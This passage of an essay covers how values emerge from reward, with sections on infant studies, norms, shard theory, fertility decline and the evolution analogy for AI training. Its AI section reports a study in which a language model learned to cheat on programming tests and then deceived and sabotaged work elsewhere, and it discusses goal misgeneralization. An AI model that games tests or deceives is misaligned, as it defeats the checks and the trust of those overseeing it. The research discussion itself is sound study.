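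A much larger replication casts doubt on the result. In 2024 ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, reported that about 49% of 567 infants in 37 laboratories chose the helper, no more than chance would produce. The replication used films instead of live puppets, and infants may learn less from a screen. But a preference as strong as the one found in 2007 should still have appeared to some extent with films. Other studies have found a preference for helpers, so the question remains open, but these experiments no longer provide firm evidence of an inborn moral sense.

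Newborns' tendency to look at simple face-like patterns is better established than an infant preference for helpers. It is also much cruder, and it is the kind of signal that Byrnes's account requires. An infant that looks at faces will learn a great deal about people, whether or not it has innate preferences about how they should behave.

### Wanting what others want

Children can learn some values from other people rather than through their own rewards. Rigoli uses the term "imitative incentive learning" for cases where seeing others pursue an outcome makes it attractive to the observer. For example, a girl whose older brother treasures football stickers may start to want them before she has held one.

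In a nursery school study published in 1980, the psychologist Leann Birch seated a child who preferred one vegetable at lunch with several children who preferred another. Over four days, the child increasingly chose the other children's favourite. The change persisted when researchers later tested the child without the others, so the child wasn't just trying to fit in at the table.

However, the children had also eaten more of the vegetable, and familiarity can make food more appealing. To isolate imitation, an experimenter would have to let children watch others seek something without trying it themselves, then check whether the children still wanted it after the others had lost interest. If so, the children would have come to value it for its own sake, much as the rats in the devaluation experiments seemed to want a cue after the sugar had become unpleasant.

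Language lets people copy values they have never seen anyone act on. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a speculative essay, argues that human values are mainly verbal concepts that people learn by association and connect only loosely to simple rewards. This would help explain how someone can care about justice in a country she has never visited. It explains less well why some moral ideas move people to act and others don't.

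*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that since early in human history, approval has rewarded behaviour and disapproval has punished it, and that this is how norms begin to spread. Norms could then vary between societies while the reward behind them stayed much the same. For example, approval could teach a child to share equally in one society and to defer to elders in another.

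If people cared only about approval, they would break norms whenever nobody could find out. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish seeking a good reputation from doing what others expect out of a sense of obligation, without seeking any benefit. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* examines whether this second motive is psychologically basic, and describes mental mechanisms for learning norms, following them and punishing those who break them.

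Byrnes's account could explain why people are honest when nobody is watching, without assuming a separate motive for honesty. Just as the thought of a hidden spider can trigger fear, the thought of a friend's disappointment could trigger a negative reward even when the friend will never know. A nurse who returns an extra £20 to an unattended till might be responding to imagined disapproval. To find out whether she also has an independent sense of obligation, researchers would need cases in which she expects the people she admires to disapprove of the honest act.

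Punishment is harder to explain by a desire for approval. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's post about approval, a reader objected that punishing a cheat wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of good values, so approval might sustain the custom but could not have started it. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflict could start it. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse, and one may get angry. People learn from many such quarrels that anger shows what someone cares about. Someone can then impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar.

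This explanation requires innate reactions to other people and a good deal of learning, but no innate concept of fairness. It also depends on a conflict leading the brain to treat a friend as an enemy, and Byrnes admits he has not worked out how this happens.

### Rules, plans and trained machines

Another objection to shard theory is that people don't just act on whichever tendency is strongest. In 2002 the neuroscientists Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman distinguished a brain network that responds to striking events from one that directs attention according to a person's current goals. A student can make herself listen to a dull lecture while her phone buzzes. Likewise, when the nurse draws up the holiday rota, she can decide on a fair rule and apply it even when it disappoints her best friend.

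Pope and Turner could reply that reward has also strengthened her habit of making rules and keeping to them, so her shard for fairness outweighs the one for friendship. That may be true, but they would still need to explain how an abstract rule prevails in a situation that is new to her and full of reminders of her friend. The experiments in which participants adopted goals on instruction suggest that the prefrontal cortex can change what counts as success within seconds. Shard theory covers the build-up of tendencies in much more detail than this kind of control.

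Pope and Turner developed the theory partly to understand AI systems trained with reward. The theory fits Turner's claim that such systems need not seek reward, since the baby's shard bids for juice rather than the reward signal. The main objection is that a more capable system might work out what its training rewards and adopt that as an explicit goal, especially if this earned it more reward than its earlier habits.

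In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. After it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated situations. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave in these other ways. Similar rewards for similar cheating therefore produced different tendencies depending on the context, as shard theory would predict. But the experiment does not show whether either model was seeking reward, since a model pursuing a high score and one that had merely learned to cheat would both have exploited the tests.

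## Contraception and small families

The contraceptive pill separates sex from pregnancy, and for nearly all of human evolution the two went together. Writers on evolution often use contraception as their main example of people departing from what natural selection favours. People have several motives for using it, and each is connected to fitness in a different way.

Sex is innately rewarding. Babies evoke care, perhaps because a simple innate response to faces and cries guides later learning. People also seek status, either because they innately want admiration or because they have learned what status brings. Before reliable contraception, a woman with these three motives would usually have had children, looked after them and competed for the food and allies that kept them alive, even without a desire for many descendants. Today a woman can enjoy sex on the pill, dote on her sister's baby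 and win a promotion without having a child.

### Births per woman

Demographers usually give fertility as births per woman. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2026) describes how this is calculated for world regions. The yearly birth rates of seven age groups, from 15–19 to 45–49, are added up and multiplied by five, because a woman spends five years in each group. Suppose the seven groups have 40, 110, 130, 100, 50, 15 and 5 babies a year per 1,000 women. The rates add up to 0.45 births per woman, and multiplying by five gives a fertility rate of 2.25 births per woman.

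The actual global fertility rate is also 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026) puts it at almost 5 in 1950. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports that nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4.

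The UN's central projection is that global fertility will fall below the replacement level in about two decades. The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think it probably already has. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* explains that they put the world's replacement level at about 2.20 births per woman because more people die young in poor countries.

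A low average does not by itself show that people are failing to maximise fitness. The rate for a single year also drops when women postpone births. Fitness is relative, and evolutionary researchers may compare a person's surviving children with those of others born at the same time, as *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* explains. If everyone had two children, everyone's fitness would be equal. The puzzle is that people could apparently raise more children than they do. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* points out that animals should reproduce more when resources are abundant, but European families shrank while living standards rose.

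### Carrying out adaptations

The anthropologist Donald Symons and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that evolution gives people adaptations that raised fitness in past environments, such as sexual desire and attachment to children, rather than the goal of maximising fitness. People act on these adaptations whether or not they still raise it. A comment on the forum post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* summarises this view as "adaptation-executors, not fitness-maximizers". The adaptations respond to things that usually correlate with fitness, such as food, mates and kin.

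Behaviour towards sperm and egg banks supports this explanation. People compete much harder for promotions and university places than for the chance to donate, and the banks have to pay donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *A lot of people want kids*, a supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children.

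The novelty of sperm banks doesn't weaken this evidence much. A man who relied on cached values would have no reason to value donating sperm if he had never done it, but a man whose goal was to leave descendants could work out the advantages as soon as he heard of it. The small number of volunteers suggests that few men have this goal, although the thought of children they will never meet may deter some.

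Many people want children, but this also differs from wanting to spread their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and protects the child from every disease. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it. This is a guess about how parents would react, so it is weaker evidence than the behaviour of donors.

One version of the theory, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls adaptive lag, attributes the decline in fertility to modern contraception, which separated sex from reproduction. This cannot explain how the decline began, because fertility in most of Europe started to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century, about a hundred years before the pill. Couples must already have wanted fewer children, or at least have acted in ways that gave them fewer. The reward of sex explains why people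 keep having sex when they use contraception, but a different motive must explain why they use it.

### Fewer children, more descendants?

Small families might increase reproductive fitness. Parents have limited time and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others, which biologists call the quantity–quality trade-off. If richer and healthier children have more children themselves, a couple could have more descendants in the long run by having fewer children.

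Suppose one couple has two children and invests heavily in them, and each later descendant has 2.5 children. Another couple has four children, and each later descendant has 1.8.

| Generation | Couple with two children | Couple with four children |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 4 |
| Grandchildren | 5 | 7.2 |
| Great-grandchildren | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 31.3 | 23.3 |

The smaller family overtakes the larger one only in the fourth generation, so a researcher who counted only as far as grandchildren would reach the wrong conclusion. It does so only because its descendants have more children each. If everyone after the first generation had two children, the couple with four children would have twice as many descendants in every generation.

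The trade-off exists in some populations. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) used two centuries of family records and found that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, larger families brought diminishing returns in fitness to landless mothers but not to landowning ones. Spacing births can also help. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert who carry their children for longer where there are many predators, which delays the next conception.

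*Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* reports that parents who stopped having children earlier had taller children on average. Short parents were more likely to stop early, so inherited height is unlikely to explain the result. Height is a reasonable sign of good health in childhood, but taller children do not necessarily leave more descendants.

A small family does not necessarily maximize fitness, even if each child in a larger family would reproduce less. If a couple with four children has a fifth, they will have fewer grandchildren only if each child's reproduction falls by more than 20%, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. If it falls by 10%, they still gain, because 5 × 0.9 = 4.5.

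*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* gives several reasons why the trade-off becomes steeper in modern economies. Children no longer produce food or income for the household, relatives live further away, and skilled jobs require years of education. When fewer children die from causes beyond their parents' control, investment in a child is also less likely to be lost. These changes make it plausible that small families could raise fitness in a country like Sweden, where researchers have counted people's descendants.

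### Four generations in Sweden

In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a test of this idea in the Royal Society paper *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success*. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of all their descendants. They measured each generation's social position by school marks, university attendance and household income, and its reproductive success by survival to adulthood, marriage before 40, and the number of children born by 2009.

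Children from smaller families got better marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more. LSHTM, a London university involved in the research, reports the same pattern for children of parents with a higher social position. The advantage of a small family was greatest when the parents were well off, and the benefits to descendants lasted up to four generations.

ProSocial World's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants* reports, however, that limiting family size reduced the total number of descendants in the long term. The adaptive explanation requires the children's advantages to lead to higher reproductive success, and they did not.

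The study has limits. Many of the youngest descendants had not finished having children by 2009, when a great-grandchild born in 1990 was 19. The parents also chose their family size, so those with few children may have differed from the others in ways that affected their descendants. But a longer study would support the adaptive explanation only if the descendants of small families began to have more children than the descendants of larger families. Otherwise nothing would make up for starting with fewer children, as in the example where everyone has two children.

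The result is strong evidence against the adaptive explanation in twentieth-century Sweden, but it does not rule the explanation out everywhere. In a society where poor children often died or could not afford to marry, the same advantages in wealth could well have produced more descendants. The Swedish parents achieved a better social position for their children, and they may have wanted it for its own sake.

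### Richer men and childless men

Other Swedish evidence suggests a smaller departure from fitness, at least for men. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe research in which middle-aged Swedish men of low status had a high risk of being unmarried. They warn that studies restricted to married people can miss this effect or even reverse it.

Suppose 90% of rich men marry and have 2 children each, while 70% of poor men marry and have an average of 2.2. A study of married men would find that poor men have more children on average. But among all men, if unmarried men have none, the rich average 1.8 children and the poor 1.54.

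Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, found a similar pattern with scores from military conscription tests. They compared brothers, which removes many differences in upbringing. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more. Most of the difference was at the bottom of the scale, which suggests that low ability makes it harder to become a father but high ability does little to increase family size.

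The relationship between social position and number of children can differ by sex and country. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, Chilean women with a higher social position had fewer children.

Seeking status may therefore still raise some men's fitness, as it probably did in the past. This fits the idea that status seeking is an evolved motive that still partly works. It is much weaker evidence that people maximise fitness, because a rich man who has two children could usually afford to raise several more.

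### What learned value adds

Average fertility has more than halved since 1950. The innate reward function can have changed very little in that time, so the decline must come from changes in people's circumstances and in what they have learned.

The temporal-difference rule helps explain why sex with contraception stays attractive. When the nurse drinks diet cola, her gut may detect that the sugar is missing, but her body has no signal for a missing pregnancy. Suppose sex triggers a reward of 1, and a baby nine months later would trigger another reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the baby adds only 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 0.07, to the value of sex, and even less if most acts do not lead to pregnancy. Contraception would therefore barely lower the cached value of sex.

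The same calculation shows why cached values cannot explain taking the pill, since its benefit is that a distant event, pregnancy, does not happen. The nurse takes each pill because she plans ahead, as she did when she took the first.

Deciding how many children to have is harder because there are so few chances to learn by trial and error. A first child may be more or less rewarding than the nurse expected, which could change her interest in a second. But she can't try both a family of two and a family of six before choosing between them. She has to estimate what another child would require, or look at how other people live.

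### Costs, copying and status

Explanations based on cost start from work by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and others on embodied capital, meaning a person's health, strength and skills. When wages depend on skill, parents can keep spending on education almost without limit, so each child becomes more expensive. Parents may judge this expense differently depending on their income. According to *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, mothers with little money or education saw the greatest economic cost in going from one child to two, but for every further child, better-off and better-educated mothers saw the greatest cost.

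That second result is odd if cost means money as a share of income, since richer mothers can more easily afford a third child. It makes more sense if they expect to spend much more on each child.

Competition for status could explain why they expect this. *Status competition, inequality, and fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) models how inequality and competition for rank affect how much parents should invest in their children. Unlike wealth, rank cannot increase for everyone at once. If every family on the nurse's street pays for a tutor, no child moves ahead of the others, but every child costs more to raise.

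Small families can spread through copying even without high costs or competition. A woman whose friends all stop at two children may come to see two as the normal number, much as children in Birch's nursery school study came to choose the vegetable that others preferred. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* distinguishes the origins of low fertility from its spread and its maintenance. Copying explains the spread well but not the origins, because someone has to have a small family before others can copy it.

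The three explanations make different predictions about what would change family size.

| Change | Cost | Copying | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education becomes cheaper for everyone | More children | Little change at first | Little change if parents spend the savings on getting ahead |
| Friends start having three children, with no change in costs | No change | More children | No change |
| Inequality rises, with average income unchanged | Fewer children only if education now pays better | No change | Fewer children |

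The middle row is the cleanest test of copying, but friends often resemble one another and live under similar conditions. A new factory that raises local wages could lead a whole group of friends to have more children, even if none of them copied the others. To isolate copying, researchers would have to find people whose friends' family sizes changed for reasons that did not directly affect the people being studied.

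The causes may also have worked one after another. The first couples might have fewer children because of costs, others might copy them, and competition might then keep families small by raising what parents think each child needs. This would explain why fertility might stay low even when the original costs fall. But this explanation could fit almost any history, so tests like those in the table are more informative than the timing of the decline alone.

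### Selection on family size

Natural selection continues when people use contraception. People with more children contribute more genes to the next generation, and if some of the differences in family size are heritable, the average should gradually rise. A standard approximation is:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. For family size, it equals the variance divided by the mean. The Chilean women had 2.665 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.361, so the differential is 1.361² / 2.665, or about 0.7.

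If heritability were between 0.1 and 0.2, selection would add roughly 0.07 to 0.14 children per woman each generation. This estimate is only illustrative, because the heritabilities are assumed. It also assumes that genes associated with large families in one generation remain so in the next, and the true change could easily be smaller. World fertility has fallen by 1.06 children per woman since 1990, a little over one generation, so other causes have recently been lowering it perhaps 8 to 15 times as fast as selection would raise it. At 0.1 per generation, selection alone would take about seven generations, or some 200 years, to raise a country's fertility from 1.4 to 2.1.

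Selection may also now act on different traits. When most couples stop at two, a couple able to have ten children leaves no more descendants than a couple barely able to have two. Genes that affect the wish for children then matter more than genes that affect the ability to conceive. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that weaker selection for high fertility, together with assisted conception, may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. This is plausible, but it too would take generations to have much effect.

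### Evolution and the training of AI

Some writers on AI use this case to argue that a system trained on one objective can end up pursuing another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares evolution to a training process and the human brain to the trained system. An AI system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might instead learn to reach red things, and nobody would notice until the doors were blue. Likewise, evolution selected human brains for fitness, but people pursue goals of their own and, in a new environment, may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy". Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it more heavily. They expect that an AI that cared about kindness as people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent something that is to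 kindness what birth control is to reproduction.

Quintin Pope, one of the two researchers behind shard theory, replies that the comparison matches the wrong processes. Evolution selected reward circuits and learning rules, but it did not train the values a person acquires in a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation and discards nearly everything the brain has learned. A modern person is therefore a new learner trained from birth in the city, rather than an ancient hunter-gatherer trained on the savannah and then released into a city. Pope concludes that her behaviour cannot show how a trained AI system will act when its surroundings change.

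Of the three gaps described earlier, Hubinger and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, describe the one between fitness and reward. They also describe goals that have no history of reward, such as staying childless. Pope accepts that reward differs from fitness, but he thinks the closer parallel to AI training is the gap, within a lifetime, between reward and what a person learns to value or adopts as a goal. Contraceptive sex provides little evidence about that gap, because the sex is still rewarding.

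Pope's distinction is sound, but the case is still relevant because it shows how a reward can stop serving its original purpose. Evolution fixed a reward function in one environment, and that function now operates in another. If developers are in evolution's position, the corresponding mistake is to choose a reward that matches what they want only under familiar conditions. Whether a system will pursue the reward it was given is a separate question. One commenter on Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that human values have already departed from the human reward system billions of times. If so, learning within a lifetime is not an entirely reassuring model either.

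Developers also have powers that evolution lacked. The forum post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares them to dog breeders, who choose both the environment and the behaviour they select for. It adds that a language model can learn the concept of what its developers want, whereas people had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their history. The post acknowledges that understanding what developers want does not guarantee acting on it. Unlike data on birth rates, experiments on trained models can test directly whether a model does so. In one such experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more deceptive in other situations.
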